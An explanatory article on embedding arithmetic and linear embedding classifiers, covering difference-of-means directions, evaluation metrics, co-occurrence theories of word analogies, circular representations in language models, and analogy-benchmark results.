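# Embedding arithmetic and linear embedding classifiers: how they work and where they succeed or fail

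## Embeddings, directions and linear classifiers

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a word, a text, an image or some other item. The numbers work as coordinates, and items with similar meanings or uses tend to be closer together than unrelated items. Embedding arithmetic treats these lists as vectors and adds or subtracts them. In the best-known example, the embedding of "king" minus that of "man" plus that of "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen", provided the search excludes the three input words.

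Subtracting embeddings also gives a way to classify items. Someone with a hundred complaints and a hundred thank-you letters can average the embeddings in each pile and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector, called a direction, along which any new letter can be scored. A linear classifier multiplies an item's embedding by such a vector, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. This takes little enough computation to run on millions of documents, or on a language model's internal state at every word it writes. Engineers can also change what the model produces by adding the vector to that internal state, which is called steering.

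### Four kinds of vector

Static word vectors came first. A model such as word2vec (Google, 2013) or GloVe (Stanford, 2014) learns one embedding, usually a few hundred numbers long, for each word in its vocabulary. The embedding is the same in every sentence, so "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to a riverbank or a financial institution.

A text embedding represents a whole sentence or document. The model processes all the words together and outputs a single vector, so "the bank closed early" and "we camped on the bank" get different embeddings. Search engines rely heavily on these embeddings, and many providers scale them to length 1.

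Joint image and text embeddings come from two networks, one for images and one for text. Developers train them together on captioned images so that the embeddings of an image and its caption are close together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example. Because images and text share one embedding space, a direction computed from sentences can sort images.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Unlike the other three kinds, which are finished outputs, an activation is an intermediate state that the rest of the model uses, so adding a vector to it can change the text that follows. One sentence yields many activations, so anyone who builds a probe (a small classifier on activations, with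 the model itself left unchanged) has to choose a layer and a position.

The algebra below is the same for all four, but evidence from one may not apply to another. For example, a subtraction that works on word2vec vectors may fail on a language model's activations.

### The geometry, in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model embeds two favourable film reviews at (3, 1) and (5, 3), so their average, m₊, is (4, 2). It embeds two hostile reviews at (0, 2) and (2, 4), so their average, m₋, is (1, 3).

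The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. For the two averages, it is 4×1 + 2×3 = 10. The length of a vector, written |v|, is the square root of its dot product with itself, which gives √20 ≈ 4.47 for m₊ and √10 ≈ 3.16 for m₋. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. Here it is 10 / (4.47 × 3.16) ≈ 0.71, the cosine of a 45-degree angle. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and is 0 for vectors at right angles. Doubling a vector doubles its dot products but doesn't change its cosine similarities, so the two measures can rank items differently when embeddings vary in length.

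A difference vector is one embedding minus another, and a difference of means is one group's average embedding minus the other's. In the sketch, the difference of means is w = m₊ − m₋ = (3, −1). It has two uses.

The first is reading, which scores a new review by taking its dot product with w. A review at (3, 2) scores 9 − 2 = 7, and one at (2, 3) scores 6 − 3 = 3. Dividing by the length of w turns these scores into projections, the distances along the direction, here about 2.21 and 0.95. The order does not change, so only the orientation of a direction matters for ranking. Turning a ranking into a decision requires a threshold, and a natural choice for these two groups is 5 (derived below). The points that score exactly 5 form the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 5. In three dimensions they would form a plane, and in more than three a flat boundary called a hyperplane.

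The second use is writing, which means adding w to an item to move it. The hostile review at (2, 3) moves to (5, 2), and its score rises from 3 to 13. In general, adding α times w raises the score by α|w|², which is 10α here, so adding a fifth of w is enough to bring the review up to the boundary. The score is certain to rise, but only experiments can show whether a model with a shifted activation then writes something more favourable or just writes worse.

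In older text classifiers, each coordinate stood for a word, so one could read the weights. *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers*, a textbook section from 2008, gives the example of a classifier that identifies news stories about interest rates. "Rate" has weight 0.67, "discount" 0.46, "dlrs" (dollars) −0.71 and "world" −0.35. A story with all four words scores 0.07, which is above the threshold of 0, so the classifier puts it in the class. The coordinates of an embedding have no such labels, so reading the weights rarely reveals what a direction represents.

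### Why the nearest average is a linear classifier

An obvious way to sort a new item x is to ask which group's average it is closer to. This sounds like a rule about distances, with no weights in it. It is in fact a linear classifier, as a few lines of algebra show. Start from the condition that x is closer to the positive average:

|x − m₊|² < |x − m₋|²

Expand both sides:

|x|² − 2x·m₊ + |m₊|² < |x|² − 2x·m₋ + |m₋|²

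The term |x|² appears on both sides and cancels. Collecting what remains gives

x·(m₊ − m₋) > (|m₊|² − |m₋|²) / 2

The weight vector is the difference between the two averages, and the threshold is half the difference between their squared lengths. *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* states the same result for the points at equal distance from the two averages. In the sketch, the threshold is (20 − 10)/2 = 5. The review at (3, 2) is at squared distance 1 from m₊ and 5 from m₋, and its score of 7 puts it on the favourable side. For the review at (2, 3), the distances are reversed and the score is 3. The boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, at right angles to the line that joins them.

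The derivation also holds when m₊ and m₋ are single embeddings, say of "good" and "bad", rather than averages of many items. If both have length 1, the threshold is zero and the rule is to pick whichever of the two has the higher cosine similarity with x. Comparing an item with two reference embeddings is therefore the same as scoring it along their difference.

The rule's main weakness is that it uses only the two averages. *Vector Space Classification*, the textbook chapter containing that section, warns that the method is inaccurate unless the classes are roughly spheres of similar radius. If hostile reviews form a tight clump and favourable ones scatter widely, a boundary halfway between the averages misclassifies many favourable reviews. Moving the threshold reduces these errors. Groups that stretch further in some directions than others may need different weights, which methods such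 as logistic regression fit from labelled examples. If one class is surrounded by the other, no hyperplane can separate them.

### Measuring performance

If 100 of 1,000 emails are fraudulent and a classifier flags 120 emails, 80 of them correctly, it misses 20 fraudulent emails and wrongly flags 40 legitimate ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all items on the correct side | 940/1,000 = 94% |
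| Precision | Share of flagged items that are positive | 80/120 ≈ 67% |
| Recall | Share of positive items that the classifier flags | 80/100 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | ≈ 0.73 |
| False-positive rate | Share of negative items that the classifier flags | 40/900 ≈ 4.4% |

When one class is rare, accuracy can make a poor classifier look good. A rule that never flags anything would be 90% accurate on these emails, but its recall would be zero. F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low, and for this rule it would be zero.

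All five figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If the positives score 7 and 4 and the negatives 5 and 3, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

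AUROC is a good way to judge a direction before choosing a threshold. But it doesn't account for how common positives are, which matters when using a classifier. Suppose the recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 4.4%, as in the table, but only one email in a thousand is fraudulent. In a million emails, the classifier would correctly flag 800 and falsely flag about 44,000. Its precision would be below 2%, even though the direction and its AUROC could be unchanged.

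These numbers mean little if they are measured on the items used to build the classifier. Researchers in document search met this problem early. *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* (Salton and Buckley, 1990) compared ways of revising a search query after a user has marked some results as relevant. A marked document will rank higher in the second search almost by construction, since the new query resembles it, and the user gains nothing from seeing it again. Before measuring recall and precision, Salton and Buckley therefore removed every document the user had already seen. This lowered the absolute scores but made the comparison between the first and second search fair.

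### Where the idea came from

One of the methods in that comparison, named after J. J. Rocchio, is based on a difference of averages. Rocchio worked it out in the mid-1960s, though the usual citation is to his 1971 publication. He asked which query vector would be most similar to the relevant documents and least similar to the rest. *The underlying theory* (2008), another section of the same textbook, gives the answer as the average of the relevant documents, m₊, minus the average of the others, m₋. For documents of length 1, a query's average cosine similarity to the relevant documents minus its average cosine similarity to the others equals its dot product with m₊ − m₋, divided by the query's length. This difference is largest when the query points in the direction of m₊ − m₋.

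Anyone who knew all the relevant documents would have no need to search for them, so Rocchio's practical version starts from the user's query and moves it towards the documents the user has marked as relevant and away from those marked as irrelevant. Salton and Buckley illustrate this with two coordinates, for "retrieval" and "information". Averaging a query at (0.7, 0.3) with a relevant document at (0.2, 0.8) gives a new query at (0.45, 0.55). Relevance feedback thus uses vectors in both ways, since it adds document vectors to the query and then scores the whole collection along the resulting vector.

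In psychology, *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (Rumelhart and Abrahamson, 1973) proposed that people solve "A is to B as C is to what?" by finding the point C + B − A, which completes a parallelogram with the other three. The study used a map of 30 mammals that Nancy Henley had made in 1969 from people's ratings of how different each pair of animals was. The map had three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 analogies, and 70.9% of their first choices were the answer closest to the predicted point, compared with 25% expected by chance. The four answers were chosen to lie at spaced distances from that point, which made the test easier than an open question.

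In a third, more demanding experiment, Rumelhart and Abrahamson taught students three invented animals through analogies alone, then asked them to rate how different each one was from the 30 real mammals. The ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with distances on the map.

Researchers still disagree about how well the parallelogram model describes human analogical reasoning. Later work found that simple similarity rules, such as picking a word close to C, explain the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram does. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had people rate answers from humans and language models, and found that the higher-rated answers fit the parallelogram more closely. They interpret this to mean that the parallelogram describes what people recognise as a good analogy better than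 it describes how people come up with one.

Psychology also has an earlier version of the nearest-average rule. *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes* (Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2015) describes Sternberg's proposal that people decide which word belongs with a set by choosing the candidate closest to the set's average. For example, when asked whether dog, mouse, cat or deer belongs with zebra, giraffe and goat, people pick deer.

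This work stayed small in scale until embeddings could be learned with little computation. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the first word2vec paper, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) removed the computationally demanding hidden layer from earlier neural networks, leaving two simple models. One predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors, and the other predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day, whereas an earlier recurrent network needed about eight weeks on a single processor for 320 million words.

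The team then wrote 19,544 analogy questions. For each one, they used Rumelhart and Abrahamson's formula to compute a point, then chose the word with the highest cosine similarity to it, excluding the words in the question. They called it somewhat surprising that such simple algebra worked. Both models had been trained only to predict words from nearby words, with no training on analogies.

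## Why subtracting embeddings can isolate a meaning

The training text and the way word2vec compresses it must explain why king − man + woman lands near queen. For static word vectors, researchers can explain most of this with counts of which words occur near each other. Explanations for language models are less complete, and some concepts, such as the days of the week, cannot be represented by a single direction.

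### From word counts to difference vectors

Let P(i) be the chance that a word picked at random from a large body of text is i, and P(i, j) the chance that a random pair of neighbouring words is i and j. If words fell in random order, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The logarithm of the ratio between the two measures how far a pair departs from chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive for words that occur together more often than chance, such as "king" and "throne", and negative for words that occur together less often.

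A list of a word's PMI with every other word would already make a usable vector, though one with tens of thousands of coordinates. Word2vec manages with a few hundred. It learns two vectors per word, w for the word as a target and c for the same word as a neighbour, and users normally discard the second after training. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that skip-gram, the word2vec model that predicts the surrounding words, reaches its training optimum when

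w_i · c_j = PMI(i, j) − log k

Here k is the number of random pairs that the training procedure compares with each real pair. The word vectors are therefore an approximate factorisation of the PMI table. They store the table in compressed form, and their dot products approximately recover its entries. GloVe's training target has a similar form.

Now subtract the vectors of two words, x and y, and take the dot product with any context word c:

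(w_x − w_y) · c = PMI(x, c) − PMI(y, c) = log [p(c | x) / p(c | y)]

where p(c | x) is the chance of finding c near x. The log k cancels, and so does the overall frequency of c. A context word that is equally common near x and near y contributes zero, so the difference vector records only the contexts in which the two words differ.

A small table of invented PMI values shows the arithmetic. The logarithms are base 2, so a PMI of 3 means two words occur together eight times as often as expected by chance, and −1 means half as often as expected.

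| | throne | beard | gown |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| woman | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| king | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| queen | 3 | −1 | 3 |

King − man is (3, 0, 1). The "beard" column is 0 because kings and men have beards equally often in this imaginary corpus. Adding woman gives (3, −1, 3), which is the row for queen.

Suppose the corpus also has many articles about the rock band Queen and about bees, so that "queen" occurs near "throne" only twice as often as chance. The first entry for queen then falls from 3 to 1. The predicted point is still (3, −1, 3), so its first entry is now 2 too high, which is a factor of four in frequency. The two gender differences also no longer match, since woman − man is (0, −3, 3) and queen − king is (−2, −3, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.90. But queen is still the nearest of the four words to the predicted point, so the answer would count as correct in an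 analogy test.

### What has to be true of the text

For the arithmetic to be exact, the ratios have to match in every column. For every context word c,

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

GloVe's designers conjectured this condition in 2014, and Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for skip-gram vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly. If the ratios match, the vector (king − queen) − (man − woman) has a dot product of zero with every context vector. The context vectors span the whole space, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, and king − queen must equal man − woman. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

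Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that needs only the four words' co-occurrence counts with one another. Under further assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) increases. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so this quantity must be the same for king and queen as for man and woman, and the same for king and man as for queen and woman. Across 14 types of analogy, they found that the arithmetic was less accurate when the quantity varied more between word pairs (a correlation of −0.70). The quantity itself correlated less strongly with actual squared distances, at about 0.5 in absolute value.

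Allen and Hospedales (2019) object in *Analogies Explained* that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore also require the four points to lie in one plane. However, a quadrilateral whose sides cross can pass both tests. For example, the steps from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and from (1, 1) to (4, 0) are equally long, and the two starting points are as far apart as the two end points, but one step goes up and the other down. Matching lengths are thus necessary for a linear analogy but not sufficient, and the ratio condition is safer to rely on.

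Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrase instead. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the text around them has the same mix of words. In their account, "man is to king as woman is to queen" implies that passages containing both "king" and "woman" have the same surrounding vocabulary as passages containing both "queen" and "man". They then derive an identity for the PMI vectors:

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

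The paraphrase error has one entry per context word c, equal to log [p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman)]. The dependence error arises because the words within each pair do not occur independently, and it shrinks if both pairs are dependent to a similar degree. The identity holds for any four words whose counts are large enough to define it, so it explains analogies only where the errors are small.

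Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested the paraphrase account of word analogies on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs that the account needs ever occurred together within a five-word window. Where they had counts, they ranked all pairs formed from the 10,000 most frequent words by how closely each paraphrased the first pair in the analogy. If the account were right, the correct pair should have ranked near the top, but its average rank was between about 700,000 and 52 million, depending on the type of analogy.

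Sparse counts could explain some of this, and Allen and Hospedales do assume a corpus large enough to avoid them. But Fournier and Dunbar trained word2vec on the same text with the same window, and it did as well on analogies as they expected. Word2vec evidently worked without the missing co-occurrences, so it is hard to treat them as the cause of its success.

### Words as bundles of attributes

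In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why text would satisfy the ratio condition. They treat each word as a list of d binary attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, agreement on attribute k multiplies two words' chance of occurring together by 1 + s_k, and disagreement multiplies it by 1 − s_k, where s_k is the strength of the attribute.

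Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so subtracting their PMIs with a given context word cancels every term except the one for gender. That term depends on the gender of the context word, and subtracting the PMIs of "man" and "woman" leaves the same term. The ratio condition then holds exactly, and a difference vector isolates one attribute.

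Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain earlier observations about the table's eigenvectors, which are simple patterns that add up to the whole table. An embedding with K dimensions keeps the K strongest patterns. Researchers had noticed that the strongest patterns already correspond to recognisable meanings, that analogies improve as K grows and then stop improving, and that analogies work better with the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio than with the ratio itself. In their model, the logarithmic table contains only one pattern per attribute plus at most one more, so extra dimensions soon add nothing. The table without the logarithm also contains patterns for products of attributes, such as royal times feminine, which distort the parallelograms.

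The fourth observation, which Chiang and colleagues reported in 2020, is that analogies still work after one removes from the corpus every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". A model with eight attributes has 256 words and 65,536 table entries, and deleting all pairs that differ only in gender changes just 256 of those entries. The gender of "king" still shows in how often it occurs near every other masculine or feminine word. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on a co-occurrence table from Wikipedia by setting the entries for each family of analogy pairs to zero, and accuracy barely fell. In a twelve-attribute version of the model, analogies worked even after random noise was added and 85% of the words were removed.

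Independent attributes are therefore enough to produce linear analogies, but the attributes of real words are only approximately independent. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out hierarchical attributes and words with several senses.

### From word vectors to language models

A language model's activation depends on the whole preceding text, so it can't be determined from a table of word pairs. Researchers who subtract activations usually appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept the network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. Counterexamples refute the strong version, while the weak version is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby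 and colleagues argue that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which concept it is trained to detect. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then trained linear probes on its activations to recover the board. Probes that labeled pieces as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that labeled them as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99%.

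At the last layer, there is a clear reason to expect linear structure. A language model scores each possible next word y by taking the dot product of its final activation h with an output vector u_y, and then converts the scores to probabilities. For two candidate words, the conversion gives

log [P(king | text) / P(queen | text)] = h · (u_king − u_queen)

The difference between two words' output vectors is therefore exactly the direction along which the model's preference for one word over the other changes. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Jiang and colleagues found that this output rule and the usual training loss together promote linear structure in the final activations.

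The same rule shows why angles inside a language model need careful interpretation. If we double the first coordinate of every final activation and halve the first coordinate of every output vector, every prediction stays the same but the angles change. Activations at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but after the change they are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that cosines presuppose a geometry that the hypothesis does not supply. This also affects anyone who uses the same vector to classify activations and to steer them. The change of coordinates doubles the first entry of a steering vector but halves the first entry of a classifier's weights, so the two can be equal in one coordinate system and differ in another.

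In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed choosing the geometry with a modified dot product, the causal inner product. It puts concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, at right angles. The same direction can then be used both to measure a concept and to change it. Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only the last layer. They also report later work showing that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly at right angles too, which weakens the experimental support.

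Linear methods tend to work best in the middle layers, where these proofs do not apply. In one broad comparison covered by the survey, probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests why networks might represent concepts as directions there as well. Much of a network's computation is multiplying by matrices and adding constants, which can handle directions with little distortion. Its layers also repeatedly rescale activations, which changes their length more than their direction. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has derived from them which concepts should be linear at which layer.

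Image and text models have a related regularity. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager and colleagues (2023) approximated CLIP's embedding of a composed phrase as a sum of one vector per component. If the embedding of "a red car" is roughly a shared vector plus one for red and one for car, then subtracting the embedding of "a blue car" leaves roughly the red vector minus the blue vector, whatever the object. Lee and colleagues cite a statistical test in which embeddings fitted an additive pattern of attributes such as gender, age and occupation better with the correct attribute labels than with shuffled ones.

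### Days, months and circles

Weekdays and months are the standard exceptions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) examined Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In both models, the activations for the seven days lay in order around a circle, which needs two dimensions, and so did those for the twelve months.

Co-occurrence also explains circles. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that when this holds, the strongest patterns in the PMI table are a sine wave and a cosine wave over the year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. A quantity that wraps around, like the month, therefore gives a loop instead of the straight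 direction that an attribute with two values gives.

The months still form a circle even if one deletes all co-occurrences between months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. Historical years form an open curve because they do not wrap around. A linear probe can still predict the year from this curve, so a curved representation doesn't rule out a linear classifier.

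Researchers disagree about how strongly the circles count against the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can produce them by compressing one-dimensional features. Whether models calculate with the circles is also in doubt. GPT-2 has them but almost never gets calendar sums right. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, then converts the result back to the circle in its late layers.

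The points between the days on the circle also seem to have no meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the part of the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday represents the time of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but steering along the part of the late-minus-early difference that lay off the circle changed it by one to two hours. An ordinary difference vector therefore worked better than the circle for time of day.

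### Where subtraction should fail

The first problem is that embedding arithmetic works less well for words that rarely occur together. Word2vec's training penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so the vectors reproduce the PMI of rare pairs less accurately. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this to explain why arithmetic solved 95% of questions about capitals but only 9% of those about currencies. In their corpus, a country and its capital occurred together a median of about 3,400 times, and a country and its currency 19 times. Lee and colleagues describe a study that found a similar pattern in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Linear relations emerged for things that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. It is still unclear whether frequency is the cause.

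Word frequency also affects averages. In the theory of Ethayarajh and colleagues, rarer words have longer vectors, so the sum of "the" and "apple" lies closer to "apple". This is useful for summarising a phrase, but a few rare seed words can dominate a group's average.

A word's single static vector mixes all its senses, weighted by how often each occurs. "Open is to closed as high is to low" makes sense to a reader, but Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the arithmetic to fail because all four words have many other uses. Context helps separate the senses. Karkada and colleagues left out "May", which is also a verb, when they plotted the months from static vectors. In a language model whose prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

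Attributes can also interact. Suppose royalty r and gender g are each coded as +1 or −1, with +1 meaning royal or female, and a word's embedding is r·a + g·b + r·g·e. Here a and b are the directions for royalty and femininity, and e captures whatever is peculiar to royal women. Queen is then a + b + e, but king − man + woman is a + b − 3e, so the prediction is off by 4e. The gender difference is 2b + 2e among royals and 2b − 2e among commoners. Averaging the two gives 2b, the pure gender direction, while using only royal pairs gives 2b + 2e. Removing this error requires balancing the royal and commoner pairs, not just adding more in the same proportion.

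Balancing the examples can't isolate a "next day" direction when the days of the week form a loop. The seven steps from each day to the next return to the starting point, so the differences add up to zero and their average has no direction. On an evenly spaced circle, the Monday-to-Tuesday and Thursday-to-Friday differences point almost opposite ways, about 154 degrees apart. But on a circle of months, the direction from January to July can still separate winter months from summer ones, because that distinction depends on only one coordinate of the circle.

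## Checking that a relation is a constant offset

If woman − man captures gender, adding it to "king", "actor" and "uncle" should give vectors close to those for "queen", "actress" and "aunt". Analogy questions like those written for word2vec test whether the difference vector from one pair of words also works for another. Researchers often call this difference an offset, and a relation has a constant offset if the same vector works for all its pairs. Scores on analogy questions depend on the relation, but also on the search formula and on which words are allowed as answers.

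### Search formulas

Let a and a* be the example pair (man and woman), b the question word (king) and d a candidate answer. The original word2vec method, now known as 3CosAdd, picks the d that maximises

cos(d, b + a* − a)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that this is equivalent to combining three separate similarities. If all word vectors have length 1, the best candidate is the one that maximises

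cos(d, b) + cos(d, a*) − cos(d, a)

The answer should therefore be similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". One large term can outweigh the other two, so Levy and Goldberg also proposed a version that multiplies, 3CosMul:

cos(d, b) × cos(d, a*) / (cos(d, a) + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Both formulas rely on a single example pair, so anything peculiar to "man" or "woman" affects the result. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, proposed two methods that learn from many pairs. The first, 3CosAvg, uses the average offset:

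cos(d, b + m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ is the average of the second words in the example pairs and m₋ the average of the first words. This is a difference of means, since averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages.

The second method, LRCos, doesn't use an offset at all. It maximises

P(d is in the target class) × cos(d, b)

LRCos estimates the probability with logistic regression, using the second words of the pairs as positive examples and the first words plus some random words as negative ones. To find the capital of France, it picks a word that has a high probability of being a capital and an embedding close to that of "France".

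### Which relations pass

Using 3CosAdd, Drozd and colleagues correctly answered 79.6% of the 19,544 word2vec questions (the Google set) with GloVe vectors and 75.1% with skip-gram vectors. These totals are inflated because questions about capitals, which are among the easiest, make up most of the semantic half. The average accuracy over the 14 categories is 67.8% for GloVe and 66.6% for skip-gram, with standard deviations between categories of 26 and 23 percentage points. 3CosAvg raises these averages to 74.2% and 78.3%.

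The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has a better balance. It contains 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among four types. Drozd and colleagues' results for skip-gram were:

| Type of relation | Example | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| World knowledge | Athens : Greece | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Word formation | able : unable | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
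| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

Only inflection does reasonably well with a single offset. GloVe shows much the same pattern, though it does somewhat better on world knowledge.

In the word-formation row, LRCos is right four times as often as 3CosAdd, so the vectors contain information that a single offset misses. Drozd and colleagues point out that words ending in "-ness" form a coherent class, which logistic regression can learn to recognise. Synonyms don't form such a class, and LRCos helps less with them. A relation can therefore fail the analogy test even though a linear classifier separates its two sides well. The classifier only has to recognise "-ness" words, whereas the analogy test also requires finding the one that belongs with "mad".

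### When the question words can be answers

All of these scores come from searches that exclude the three words in the question. Suppose man is at (1, 0), woman at (1, 0.3), king at (3, 0) and queen at (3.4, 0.5). King − man + woman is then (3, 0.3). Its straight-line distance is 0.30 from king and 0.45 from queen, so the search returns queen only if it excludes king.

3CosAdd actually ranks words by cosine, which would put queen first with these coordinates anyway. In real embeddings, though, a question word usually ranks first by cosine too, most often b. Drozd and colleagues report that accuracy fell to zero when Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the question words as answers.

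Excluding the input words can also produce correct answers for the wrong reason. If a and a* are very similar, the offset is short and the search may return the nearest neighbour of b. Linzen found that choosing this neighbour, without using the offset, gave the correct answer 70% of the time for singular and plural nouns. *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) showed that two better-performing methods also depend on similarity between the words. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that 3CosAdd becomes less accurate as the related words become less similar.

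A little algebra shows how alike two offsets must be for the correct answer to beat b. Let o_a = a* − a and o_b = b* − b, where b* is the correct answer. The prediction b + o_a is closer to b* than to b when

|o_a − o_b|² < |o_a|²

Expanding the left side and cancelling |o_a|² gives

o_a · o_b > |o_b|² / 2

If the offsets are equally long, their cosine similarity must be above 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. For word vectors of length 1, ranking by cosine gives the same condition. In the example, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.205, so king ranks first. The man–woman offset is so short that king would rank first even if the two offsets were parallel. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the offsets in the standard tests are too dissimilar for the arithmetic to work, so short offsets don't seem to be the main problem in real embeddings.

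These objections have reasonable replies. Linzen himself notes that the prediction is unlikely to land exactly on a word, so any test needs a rule for choosing a nearby one. "King" is also not a sensible answer to a question that already contains it. Excluding it does no harm if the goal is to find a word, but it matters if the score is supposed to show that the offset is constant. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) evaluates its methods both with and without the exclusion, so readers can see the difference.

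To address this, Linzen compared the offset method with baselines that ignore the offset. According to Drozd and colleagues, none of the alternatives he tried consistently beat 3CosAdd. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison on BATS, including a baseline that returns the nearest neighbour of one of the question words. With word2vec, this baseline and 3CosAdd scored 39.4% and 77.5% respectively on inflection, 19.6% and 31.9% on word formation, 6.8% and 13.7% on world knowledge, and 6.6% and 6.2% on word meaning. The offset thus roughly doubled accuracy on inflection and world knowledge but did not improve it on word meaning.

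These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Drozd and colleagues, who used different vectors and searched about 300,000 words. The word2vec search here covered about 50,000 words, and having fewer candidates makes the task easier.

### Newer embeddings

Mahajan and colleagues compared thirteen models, all from 2024 or earlier. They entered each word on its own and excluded the words in each question from the possible answers. The table shows overall BATS accuracy for seven of the models.

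| Model | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada-002 | 41.2% | 44.7% | 37.5% |
| Google PaLM 2 Gecko | 39.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| GloVe | 34.8% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| word2vec | 32.3% | 38.6% | 46.1% |
| Sentence-BERT | 24.3% | 26.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5% | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5.3% |

The two commercial embedding models do best overall, but not on every type of relation. With 3CosAdd, ada-002 gets 67.7% on word formation, compared with 35.1% for GloVe, but 11.5% on world knowledge, compared with 26.2% for GloVe. The older GloVe could therefore be better for finding a direction for countries and capitals.

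Llama 3's offsets do worse than the nearest-neighbour baseline in this test. On inflection, 3CosAdd scores 7.9% and the baseline 10.0%. The setup may partly explain this, because Mahajan and colleagues gave the model each word without context and took the activation at the final layer, where a language model is about to predict the next word.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, got much better results from the older Llama 2 7B. They put each word after a short phrase, such as "She travelled to" for place names, and tested activations from different layers. Simple arithmetic on these activations was 47% accurate.

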